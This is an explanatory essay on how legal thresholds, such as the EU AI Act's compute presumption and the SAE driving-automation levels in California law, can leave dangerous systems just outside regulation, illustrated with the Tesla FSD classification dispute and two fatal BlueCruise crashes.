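# Threshold definitions in AI law and the dangerous systems that fall just below them

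## What a threshold definition is and how it can miss its target

A threshold definition sets a line that determines which systems, firms or uses are subject to a set of legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Suppose two companies build similar models from similar data, but one uses 1.01 × 10^25 operations and the other uses 0.99 × 10^25. The first company must notify the European Commission, evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against attack. The presumption does not apply to the second company's model, although a user who tried both would probably notice no difference.

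A rule's scope definition sets which systems, firms or uses the rule applies to. A threshold is the value or category boundary at which the rule's duties start or stop applying. The EU's threshold uses a count of operations, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for the danger legislators had in mind, which nobody can measure directly.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the speed at which computers perform them. It is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 processor completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand of them would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold.

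Other thresholds run between categories. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving software into six levels, and many legislators have borrowed its scale.

| Level | Name | What the software does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
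| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout, ready to take over at once |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, under set conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives, under set conditions, and can bring the car to safety unaided | Nothing while the system is engaged |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing while the system is engaged |

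Engineers call a system at Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system. A Level 2 car and a Level 3 car in the same motorway queue may follow the car in front in the same way, but they differ in who has to watch the road. Autonomous-vehicle laws commonly apply only from Level 3 up. This boundary is also a proxy for danger, and it works well only if the human that the Level 2 design relies on is watching.

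### Why legislators like lines

Compute thresholds are attractive partly because the obvious alternative, regulating "AI" as such, works badly. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) argues that, by the usual requirements for legal definitions, existing definitions of AI are far too broad and too vague, and that it is debatable whether anyone could apply them in practice. A count of the operations used in training avoids these problems. Heim and Koessler, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, point out that a developer can calculate it cheaply and can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator need not wait for the product. The companies that rent out the processors can confirm the figure without seeing any trade secrets. And because compute costs money, a compute threshold leaves out universities and small firms and covers the companies best able to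 pay for compliance.

A fixed line also tells a firm in advance whether the law applies to it. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer thought this benefit real but often overstated. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), he put more weight on how rules distribute power. A police officer who may ticket only drivers exceeding 55 miles per hour decides only how fast a car was going, while an officer told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what counts as safe. A numerical threshold likewise leaves the decision about which AI models deserve scrutiny to whoever set the number, rather than to the official who applies it.

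### Over- and under-inclusion

A threshold sometimes falls in the wrong place for a particular case. Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation with a justification behind it. The justification for a minimum driving age is that only responsible people should drive, and the generalisation is that people become responsible at sixteen. The rule is over-inclusive because it covers cases its purpose does not require, such as some fifteen-year-olds who would drive carefully. It is also under-inclusive because it misses cases its purpose should cover, such as some forty-year-olds who drive recklessly.

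For Schauer, a rule is entrenched, meaning that officials treat its generalisation as a reason to decide as it directs, even in cases where doing so defeats the rule's purpose. If they could set it aside whenever it misfired, it would be a rule of thumb. Having rules therefore means accepting some misfits. Judith Wagner DeCew's review of Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains that he did not regard an over- or under-inclusive rule as defective, though each misfit raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

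Schauer also noticed that the two errors are not equally easy to repair. Under a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule, a doorman who admits a well-behaved guide dog seems to assert little authority, while one who turns away a bear seems to be making up a new rule. Reaching something the rule omits is even harder with a statute, because a court may infer that legislators left it out on purpose. Schauer warned that the contrast between the two errors rests on a view about which official mistakes are worse, and he left open how strongly anyone should draw the inference about legislators' intent. Still, the contrast suggests why regulators can exempt a harmless system just above a threshold more easily than they can regulate a dangerous one just below it, which requires another source of authority.

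Technology adds a further difficulty because, as Schauer observed, even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when it is adopted can fit badly in circumstances its drafters could not have imagined.

### A worked example with ten models

Ten invented AI models illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each has a true risk score from 0 to 10, and any model scoring 6 or more is dangerous enough to deserve special duties. The regulator sees only the compute column, not the risk scores.

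| Model | Training compute (10^24 operations) | True risk | Line at 10 | Line at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | rightly out | rightly out |
| B | 2 | 7 | **missed** | **missed** |
| C | 4 | 1 | rightly out | rightly out |
| D | 6 | 3 | rightly out | needlessly in |
| E | 8 | 6 | **missed** | rightly in |
| F | 9 | 8 | **missed** | rightly in |
| G | 11 | 4 | needlessly in | needlessly in |
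| H | 15 | 7 | rightly in | rightly in |
| I | 30 | 3 | needlessly in | needlessly in |
| J | 60 | 9 | rightly in | rightly in |

With the line at 10 (the EU's 10^25), the law covers four models, two of them harmless, and misses three of the five dangerous ones. With the line at 5, it covers seven models, three of them harmless, and misses one dangerous one. Lowering the line to 2 would add B, but also C. No threshold classifies all ten models correctly, even though compute is a fairly informative proxy here (the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.5).

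Where to put the line depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving it from 10 to 5 brings in two dangerous models and one harmless one, so the move is worthwhile unless a needless inclusion does more than twice as much harm as a miss. That depends on the duties the law imposes. If a firm above the line must only notify the regulator and test its model, a needless inclusion does little harm and a low line makes sense. If the law requires expensive precautions or bans the model, the higher line may be better.

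Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and they conclude that regulators should use it as an initial filter. Evaluations of the model would then determine which precautions its developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute is too remote from risk to determine when a developer may go ahead with something dangerous.

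Models B and I illustrate two objections that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. He named no such model, so this objection was a forecast. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions when a large system performed them. A further objection, not shown in the table, was that a law aimed only at the biggest models could give the public a false sense of security about the rest.

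### The definitional cliff

Placing the line slightly wrong would matter much less if duties grew gradually across it. Adam Kolber, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, introduced terms for this in a 2014 article, "Smooth and Bumpy Laws", and restated them in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016). A legal input and output have a smooth relationship when a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch and the light in a room. The relationship is bumpy when a gradual change in the input sometimes does nothing and sometimes has a dramatic effect, as with an ordinary light switch. Kolber's example is the extra punishment that some American states impose for selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school, which in Arkansas can add ten years to a sentence. Dealers 100 and 900 feet away face the same increase, while a dealer 1,001 feet away faces none.

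A definitional cliff is a threshold in a system's features at which its maker's duties jump from few or none to many. The 10^25-operation threshold that separates the two companies is an example.

Whether a law is smooth or bumpy is a separate question from whether it is a rule, which fixes its content in advance, or a standard, which leaves someone to judge case by case. A flat $100 fine for driving above the limit is a bumpy rule. A fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is also a rule, but a much smoother one. A ban on "driving at an unsafe speed" is a standard, but it is just as bumpy as the flat fine if every offender pays the same $100. Replacing the 10^25 threshold with a phrase such as "models that pose serious risks" would therefore keep the abrupt change in legal treatment and make it harder to tell where that change occurs.

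Cliffs make errors in placing the line more serious. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) argues that a slightly misplaced line distorts outcomes only slightly under a smooth law but can distort them massively under a bumpy one. The paper is mostly about juries, who must separate murder from manslaughter with little idea of where the boundary lies or what sentence depends on it. Those who set compute thresholds have only somewhat more information, since Heim and Koessler concede high uncertainty about how much risk comes with any given amount of compute. In the table, moving the line from 10 to 8 would leave models E and F unchanged but take their makers from no special duties to all of them.

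As Kolber also recognised, smoothing matters less than choosing the right input. If duties rose steadily with compute, the cliff would disappear, but model B would still have almost no duties. Legislators also have reasons to prefer bumpy laws, and Kolber lists lower costs of deciding cases, less discretion for officials and clearer notice to the public. The economists Sallee and Slemrod, who study "notches" in taxes and subsidies, add that a step is easier to notice and administer than a sliding scale. They object, however, that notches give people large financial rewards for small changes that do society little good.

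### How a dangerous system ends up outside

Models B, E and F all fall below the higher threshold, and the table does not include the reasons. A dangerous system can fall outside a legal regime because the proxy is a poor measure of its danger. B, for example, could be a small, specialised model whose danger has little to do with its size.

A system can also fall outside a definition because its maker's classification excludes it. The SAE levels of driving automation describe what a system's designers intend, including the role they assign to the human, so software designed for a supervising driver is Level 2 no matter how poorly customers supervise it.

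Or the developer may have designed the system to stay below the line. F's developer may have planned to use 11 units of compute, then cut this to 9 after its lawyers saw the plan. A notch encourages this behaviour. Heim and Koessler think this is a modest problem for compute thresholds, because a developer who cuts compute generally gets a less capable, and so less dangerous, model. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the developer does not make up the lost capability by other means.

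These explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is the measure, a better one would bring in B. If the problem is that makers classify their own systems, the natural remedy is to let someone else decide. If makers deliberately avoid the threshold, the law might need duties that increase gradually, or a power to designate particular systems below it. A regulator who mistakes one cause for another may spend years on a reform that leaves the dangerous system below the threshold.

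Conduct or products outside a special regime are still subject to other law. New York has an offence of reckless assault that covers violent shaking only when the victim is under five. Kolber notes that the harm to a child of five or older is about as severe. Prosecutors can still use the general law of assault in those cases. Similarly, a Level 2 car outside an autonomous-vehicle statute is still a motor vehicle, and its maker still faces recalls and lawsuits. Heim and Koessler expect other regulation to deal with part of the danger from low-compute AI models. A system just outside a special regime can be called an intermediate system if it shares important hazards with the systems inside. Whether its position is a problem depends on how well other law handles those hazards.

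### The argument in four premises

The complaint that threshold definitions let dangerous systems through is really a chain of four claims.

1. The line rests on a proxy for danger.
2. Systems just below the line can be as dangerous as systems above it.
3. Other law does not deal with those systems adequately.
4. Another form of definition would do better.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and even the strongest advocates of compute thresholds state it. The second is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between cars and AI models. A made-up table can show that such systems are possible but not that they exist. If the third premise is false, the exclusion may do little harm, because other laws can still regulate the excluded system effectively.

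The fourth premise is the one critics most often leave unargued. Schauer asked whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand over one that makes ten. He argued that one bad result under a rule does not prove that officials would do better without it, because officials also make mistakes, some of them while trying to correct the rule's. So a single death in a Level 2 car, or a single dangerous model at 9 × 10^24 operations, cannot establish the premise without a comparison of error rates. But Schauer did not think the comparison always favours rules. He had some sympathy for the view that people tend to overestimate how often officials get things wrong and to give too little weight to the harm caused when government does too little.

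## How driving law defines an autonomous vehicle and why Level 2 falls outside

The line between Level 2 and Level 3 comes from J3016, in which SAE International defines its six levels. Engineers wrote it to give themselves a shared vocabulary for discussing driving software. Legislators then used its terms to decide which companies need a permit. A regulator applying such a law often has little evidence beyond the sight of a car moving down a street with somebody in the driver's seat.

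### The vocabulary of J3016

J3016 starts from the dynamic driving task, meaning everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. *Order to Adopt*, which contains the current rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), uses the same term and divides the task into steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. Choosing a destination or scheduling a trip does not count.

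Monitoring and responding are together called "object and event detection and response". A driver does this when they see a child near the kerb, guess that the child may run out, and slow down. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2016), a Level 2 system controls steering and speed and does a limited amount of this detection and response, while a system at Levels 3 to 5 does all of it. Level 2 software must find the lane to stay in it, for example, but the human is responsible for whatever the software misses. In its briefing slides, SAE International calls the step up to Level 3 a "bright line" between low and high automation.

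Fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for motorway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. In a fallback, either the user takes over the driving or the car reaches a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop. A Level 3 system may rely on the human for fallback, but a Level 4 system may not.

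The levels describe features rather than cars. A coalition made this objection to California's draft rules in 2016, in *Coalition provides comments on California's proposed regulations for autonomous vehicles*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank. It pointed out that the draft used "autonomous vehicle(s)" 189 times, although J3016 recommends against terms that treat the vehicle as the thing being automated. One car might have a Level 2 feature for motorways and a Level 4 feature for parking, so its level would depend on which feature was on.

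### Who decides the level

The levels describe design intent, so the manufacturer determines a feature's level, along with the system's requirements and operational design domain, according to a copy of J3016 on Alibaba Cloud's developer site. J3016 sets no minimum performance for any level, so a Level 2 feature that hardly ever makes a mistake keeps its classification, as does a Level 4 prototype that runs red lights.

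Suppose two companies run identical software on the same street, each with a person behind the wheel who is told to watch the road and step in when necessary. One company sells the software as a driver-assistance product and plans nothing more. The other is developing a taxi that will eventually have no driver. Because the companies' plans differ, the first car has a Level 2 feature and the second has a Level 4 feature under test. A bystander could not tell the cars apart, nor could a regulator who knew only how often each person had to intervene.

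This makes sense for engineers, who have to settle what the human will do before they build anything. If levels followed performance, a feature might change level with each software update. But when a legislature bases a permit requirement on the level, the company itself supplies the information used to decide whether it needs a permit.

Regulators do not have to accept that fact. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation told manufacturers to determine their own levels "in conformity with" SAE's definitions. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, would review the designations and advise a manufacturer if it disagreed. But to dispute a designation, the agency would need evidence of what the company intended.

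### California's statute

California's definition predates J3016. A 2012 law, now section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, defines autonomous technology as technology with the "capability to drive a vehicle without the active physical control or monitoring" of a human operator. In the 2019 text, which LegalFix's *Section 38750* (2019) reproduces, an autonomous vehicle was any vehicle with that technology integrated into it.

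Legislators also excluded driver assistance. The list in Legalfina's *Section § 38750*, a copy of the current text, includes automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and traffic jam assistance, followed by "other similar systems". These are excluded only if they are "not capable, collectively or singularly, of driving the vehicle" without a human's active control or monitoring, which is the same idea the definition depends on. A feature sold as traffic jam assistance would lose the exclusion if it could drive the vehicle without a human actively controlling or monitoring it.

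If a car counts as autonomous, the company testing it must have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent, and may put only its own employees, contractors or other designated people behind the wheel. Beyond testing, nobody may operate the car on public roads until the DMV approves an application. The company must certify, among other things, that the car records sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) explained that autonomous status would also have required Tesla to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, and that the state published such reports. The autonomous-vehicle law imposes none of these requirements on cars outside the definition.

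"Capability" can mean at least three things, and each produces a different law.

| Meaning of "capability" | Lane keeping with adaptive cruise control | Supervised prototype of a driverless taxi | Finished driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can keep driving unwatched, however badly | Arguably in | In | In |
| It can drive unwatched safely | Out | Out | In |
| Its maker is building it to drive unwatched | Out | In | In |

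The statute's provisions suggest that legislators intended the meaning in the last row. They excluded ordinary driver assistance, and they wrote rules for testing with a driver on board, which would be pointless if the law didn't cover prototypes. But a regulator who adopts that meaning has to find out what the maker is trying to build.

### Uber's test cars

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving cars without a testing permit. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel of each car. The company argued that because its cars could not drive without constant monitoring, the law's definition of an autonomous vehicle did not cover them. The DMV ordered Uber to stop and, about a week later, revoked the cars' registrations. Uber then moved the cars to Arizona.

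In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith recalled the objection he had made at the time. He pointed out that the statute expressly provides for companies to test autonomous vehicles with a driver, who must sit in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and be ready to take over immediately. If the need for monitoring took a car outside the definition, this provision would cover no cars. Smith wrote that "autonomous vehicles testing with a driver" might be an oxymoron, but legislators cannot have meant it to be "a null set".

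Smith also suggested how to reconcile the definition with the testing provision. A prototype arguably has the capability to drive unmonitored but has not yet been shown to do so safely, which is why a human is present. He compared the prototype to children who can drive a car but perhaps not safely, though he warned that the analogy was imperfect.

The null-set argument is very strong against Uber, because Uber's reading would have exempted every company that kept a safety driver, including the ones that already had permits. The comparison with Tesla's Autopilot was harder to answer, since Autopilot also steered and controlled speed under supervision and needed no permit. In 2016 Smith distinguished the two companies on the grounds that Uber called its cars self-driving and put them on the road to develop the technology, while Tesla did not call its cars self-driving and their owners used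 them mainly to get somewhere.

The DMV's later regulations addressed Uber's argument but left the comparison unresolved. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) defines an autonomous test vehicle as one whose technology performs the driving task but requires a human to "continuously supervise" it. The next paragraph excludes vehicles with driver-assistance systems that cannot perform the driving task on a sustained basis without a person's "constant control or active monitoring". An unfinished prototype could fit both descriptions, because it performs the whole driving task but cannot safely do so unsupervised.

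### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software fell into this gap. In October 2020 the company began giving selected owners a beta version that could drive on city streets. It told the DMV that the software was Level 2. The Car Guide's *Tesla Admits Full Self-Driving is Just Level-2 Autonomy* observed that the software described in Tesla's letter fell far short of what its name and the company's public boasts implied. Tesla also asked the DMV to exempt it from reporting as an autonomous-vehicle tester, arguing that a driver had to supervise the beta at all times. According to the news site Electrek, the DMV accepted this.

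Critics did not dispute that drivers had to supervise FSD. Smith distinguished a feature's functional level, which is what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what its developer hopes it will eventually do. He agreed that FSD was functionally Level 2, a driver-assistance system, but aspirationally it was an automated driving system. Its name described that goal, and "beta" meant it was still in development.

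Smith then turned to Tesla's conduct. Tesla was developing a system it called "full self-driving", partly by running beta versions on public roads. It chose customers to run them and told those customers to supervise closely, because the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had explained that internal testing could not cover every hardware configuration in every condition, "hence public beta". California's statute lets manufacturers designate test drivers who are neither employees nor contractors. Smith concluded that Tesla's chosen customers were acting as test drivers under the statute, and that Tesla should follow the testing rules.

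William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar result through J3016 in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (Widen and Koopman, 2021). They argued that the beta qualified as Level 3 or 4, so letting selected customers test it broke California law. In a blog post, Koopman (2021) explained that under section 8.2 of J3016, a feature is Level 4 even while a human supervises it in testing, if its makers intend it eventually to operate with no human needed for safety. As evidence of Tesla's intent, he cited the product's name, some promotional videos and the company's statements about robotaxis. He later noted that his fuller analysis with Widen had put the beta at Level 4.

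In Koopman's view, a company can either deploy a Level 2 feature or test a Level 4 one, but it cannot claim to be doing both. The two activities need different safety justifications. A company testing a Level 4 feature should use skilled safety drivers to catch the prototype's mistakes. A company selling a Level 2 feature has to show that it is acceptably safe for ordinary customers to use, even when they become complacent. A prototype sold to customers under a Level 2 label lacks a skilled safety driver and may not yet be safe with an ordinary one.

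Smith also noted that later editions of J3016 state that "it is incorrect to classify" an automated driving feature as driver assistance merely because testing it on the road requires supervision. The DMV's regulations cited an earlier edition without that sentence, so someone applying them literally in 2021 could have missed the clearest statement against Tesla's position.

### The replies

Tesla's main argument, that the driver remained responsible at all times, did little to distinguish FSD from a prototype, because the driver in a test car must also watch the road and take over when needed. Koopman noted that an instruction to pay attention applies equally to Level 2 products and Level 4 test vehicles. Uber's argument in 2016 had the same flaw.

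In a January 2022 letter quoted in Tesla North's *California DMV to 'Revisit' Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta Regulation* (2022), the DMV also cited a November 2020 demonstration in which the software could not drive safely on its own. If "capability" means safe capability, Tesla's cars were not autonomous vehicles. But by that test, neither were Uber's, which the DMV had ordered off the road, nor those of most companies that held testing permits. The DMV could have relied on the demonstration consistently only if it also believed that Tesla was not trying to remove the driver.

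Tesla's best reply on this point was that J3016 concerns the feature as its makers designed it, and a company may sell a supervised product now while hoping to build an unsupervised one later. Almost every carmaker with a driver-assistance system could describe it as a step towards automation. If a general ambition were enough, the law would cover a large share of new cars, including those with the lane keeping and adaptive cruise control that legislators excluded by name. Their owners would be driving unapproved autonomous vehicles. The critics would answer that Tesla had attached the ambition to this particular software, through the product's name and the company's plans for the cars that ran it.

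Smith's approach avoids the worst of this over-inclusion because he looks for evidence that a company is testing a particular feature on its way to automation. But it makes names, videos and remarks on earnings calls legal evidence, so a company that describes its software modestly can avoid duties that a company making bolder claims must accept for the same software. A carmaker planning a product would also find it harder to tell in advance whether it needs a permit. Based on Tesla's public statements, Widen and Koopman had the better reading of J3016. It is less certain that they also had the better reading of the statute, because legislators wrote "capability" and did not mention goals.

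### The DMV revisits the question

Lena Gonzalez, who chaired the state senate's transportation committee, wrote to the DMV on 7 December 2021. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Testing* (Gonzalez, 2021) describes videos in which only quick action by the driver seemed to have prevented a collision. Gonzalez said she could not tell whether the videos were authentic, and asked whether the trials endangered the public.

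The DMV replied in January 2022 that it would "revisit" its approach because of recent software updates, videos showing dangerous use, open NHTSA investigations and the opinions of other experts. Later that year Tesla demonstrated the beta again at the agency's Sacramento headquarters, with three outside consultants present, including Smith. CarExpert's *Tesla demos Full Self-Driving technology to US regulator* reported that Tesla had tried to keep the consultants out, complaining that they had made negative public statements about the company.

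By then about 160,000 drivers in North America had access to the beta, which made it harder to describe them as a select group of testers. If FSD was an autonomous vehicle, the increase did not help Tesla's legal position, because the statute requires DMV approval for any use on public roads beyond testing.

No public reclassification followed. The DMV instead pursued Tesla over its advertising, in a case it had filed in July 2022. CarExpert reported that one of the statements the DMV objected to was a claim that the system could complete short and long trips while the person behind the wheel did nothing. Widen and Koopman could have used the same claim as evidence of design intent. The DMV considered it misleading because the cars could not do what it described. When the agency decided the case in December 2025, it still called the features driver assistance in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated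 California State Law*.

### A definition that includes the maker's goal

California has since rewritten both layers of its law. In 2024 legislators added Levels 3, 4 and 5 to the statute's definition of an autonomous vehicle, citing the April 2021 edition of J3016 "as may be revised". SAE can therefore affect the statute's scope by revising J3016. Legislators kept the old "capability" wording and the exclusion for driver assistance.

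The DMV went further in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, which also opened the state's roads to driverless lorries, as Reuters' *California adopts new rules allowing manufacturers to test and deploy heavy-duty autonomous* (2026) reported. The rules define an autonomous vehicle as one that is "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Levels 3 to 5. Under them, having a person monitor the car does not affect whether it is an autonomous test vehicle, the point Uber had contested. The DMV may use any relevant information to decide a car's status. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that it added examples, including manufacturers' demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources, to make clear what it might rely on. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) shows that it deleted the driver-assistance exclusion from its regulations, although the one in the statute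 remains.

Smith, Widen and Koopman had asked for something close to this. A company's label no longer decides the classification if its public statements contradict it. But the new definition also contains an older phrase requiring that an autonomous vehicle be "capable of operating without" a person's control or monitoring. A company could still argue that its software lacks this capability, and that the statute, which a regulation cannot override, uses the same word. The new text also does not specify how definite a goal must be. It is still unclear how the DMV will apply the definition to software in customers' cars.

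That question will become more pressing as software needs less supervision. In 2025 Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla about new functionality that seemed to contradict Level 2 status. She cited two public statements made that August by Tesla or its representatives (Topka, 2025). According to one, an update would "reduce the need for driver attention"; according to the other, development was moving towards fewer reminders to watch the road. Under the definition in an NHTSA information request, a Level 2 driver must remain "fully and continuously engaged". A series of updates could move a feature away from that definition without its maker ever announcing a new level.

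Other agencies have to decide whether to use the DMV's category. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, has been considering new rules for autonomous ride-hailing. Tesla runs a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area with a driver in each car using Level 2 software. It markets the service as using "Robotaxi technology", but Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep Robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025) compared it to riding with an Uber driver who owns a Tesla and switches on FSD. Tesla has a charter-carrier permit for the service, which EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) noted is the kind that limousine companies hold.

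Waymo, whose taxis have no driver, wanted the commission to expand its transparency requirements. Tesla argued that requiring quarterly reports from Level 2 services would be "burdensome", according to Electrek (2026). In a February 2026 filing, Tesla (2026) agreed with Lyft that Level 2 cars should stay outside the commission's autonomous-vehicle programmes because the vehicle code does not classify them as autonomous. It said it did not oppose reasonable rules for Level 2 ride services, as long as the commission considered them separately.

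## What the crash record shows about partial automation

Excluding Level 2 cars from autonomous-vehicle law makes sense only if their drivers watch the road, and research and crash investigations suggest that many do not.

### Why supervising a reliable machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of supervising automated systems in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, but they then ask a person to check the machine's work and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators who rarely control the process by hand also lose the skill to do so, which they need when something unusual goes wrong.

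Drivers at motorway speed have a few seconds to diagnose a fault, compared with the minutes a control-room operator may have, and they usually have no training beyond a driving licence.

Later research on drivers fits Bainbridge's account. Much of it appears in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot make rules. Several studies on real roads found that drivers handle phones and touchscreens more when Level 2 software is on, and look away from the road for longer at a time. In another study, drivers using systems that required hands on the wheel set off a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. In a survey of owners of three makers' cars, the share comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving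 ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the maker.

Drivers who look up only now and then can still miss hazards or respond too late. In a laboratory study where only 1% of driving scenes contained a hazard, people who saw each scene briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. In a simulator study of manual driving, people who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard, and crashed more often than those who had looked away for less time. Drivers may also see a hazard and do nothing because they expect the car to deal with it.

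Researchers call this automation complacency. A user who has watched a system work many times stops checking it, and the better the system works, the more reason the user has to stop. Improving the software can therefore make the car more dangerous for a while. The crash rate from software failures is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the driver misses. Better software lowers the failure rate but may raise the share that drivers miss. The figures below are invented.

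| Miles driven per software failure | Share of failures the driver misses | Miles driven per resulting crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 25% | 400,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 10,000,000 |

The software fails a tenth as often in the second row as in the first, but crashes are twice as frequent because the driver misses twenty times as large a share of the failures. This effect is limited because the share missed cannot exceed 100 percent. The last row, where nobody is watching, has the lowest crash rate.

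There is evidence that drivers pay less attention as partial automation improves. In a comparison of two generations of Level 2 systems from the same maker, drivers did considerably more non-driving tasks with the later one, which steered for longer without interruption. The comparison does not show whether drivers' attention falls faster than the software improves. By contrast, systems that let the driver share the steering follow the lane less precisely but keep drivers more engaged, apparently because the driver can feel the system's imprecision.

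### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. A camera on the steering column tracks their eyes and head, and the car alerts them if they look away for five continuous seconds. This checks attention more directly than sensing force on the steering wheel, as Tesla's Autopilot did in the first fatal Level 2 crash the NTSB investigated, in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of that trip and had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. BlueCruise also did well in independent ratings of Level 2 systems, so the two crashes that follow did not involve an unusually careless design.

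At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit a Honda that had stopped in its lane in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone and did not brake or swerve. The road was straight and lit, and the Ford's driver had a clear view for about 12 seconds before the crash. Another driver, some seconds ahead, had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

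The camera data cover the last five seconds before impact. In that time the driver looked three times at the central screen, where the car was showing directions to a charging station, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, or one second in total. Each glance at the road reset the five-second timer, so the car gave no alert during that time, and the software classified him as attentive. The car had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that he had been looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

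The second crash happened eight days later in Philadelphia, at 3:16 a.m. A Ford Mach-E with BlueCruise on was doing 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. It struck a Hyundai whose driver had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota. The Hyundai and Toyota drivers both died. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked.

In this case the camera system recorded the driver looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, and it rated her attentive with high confidence. But a still image taken two seconds before impact showed her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in an identical car and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The software consistently classified him as looking at the road.

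Both cars also had automatic emergency braking, which was switched on but did not activate. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems combining radar and cameras to recognise a stationary car at night and at such speeds. Above 65 mph, the cruise control was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles, so the driver was the only safeguard left in both crashes. The limit exists because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention this limit.

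In the San Antonio crash, the driver of the stopped Honda had a blood alcohol level around four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why the car was there. Police saw no sign of intoxication in the Ford's driver. In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB estimated that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis.

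The agency found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. For the Philadelphia crash, it listed alcohol first, possibly made worse by cannabis, along with distraction due to overreliance on the system and misuse of it. It also faulted Ford for not properly linking its speed-limiting feature to BlueCruise. Drivers could leave that feature off or set it to allow 20 mph over the limit.

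The drunk driver doing 72 in a 45 zone might have killed someone in any car. San Antonio is better evidence of complacency, since the driver was apparently sober, knew the system and had plenty of time to react. But people also look at navigation screens while driving manually, and nobody can show that he would have looked up sooner with BlueCruise off. The two cases do establish that a well-regarded monitoring system classified both drivers as attentive while they were failing to watch the road. Everyone who died was outside the Fords and had no say in whether the drivers used the software.

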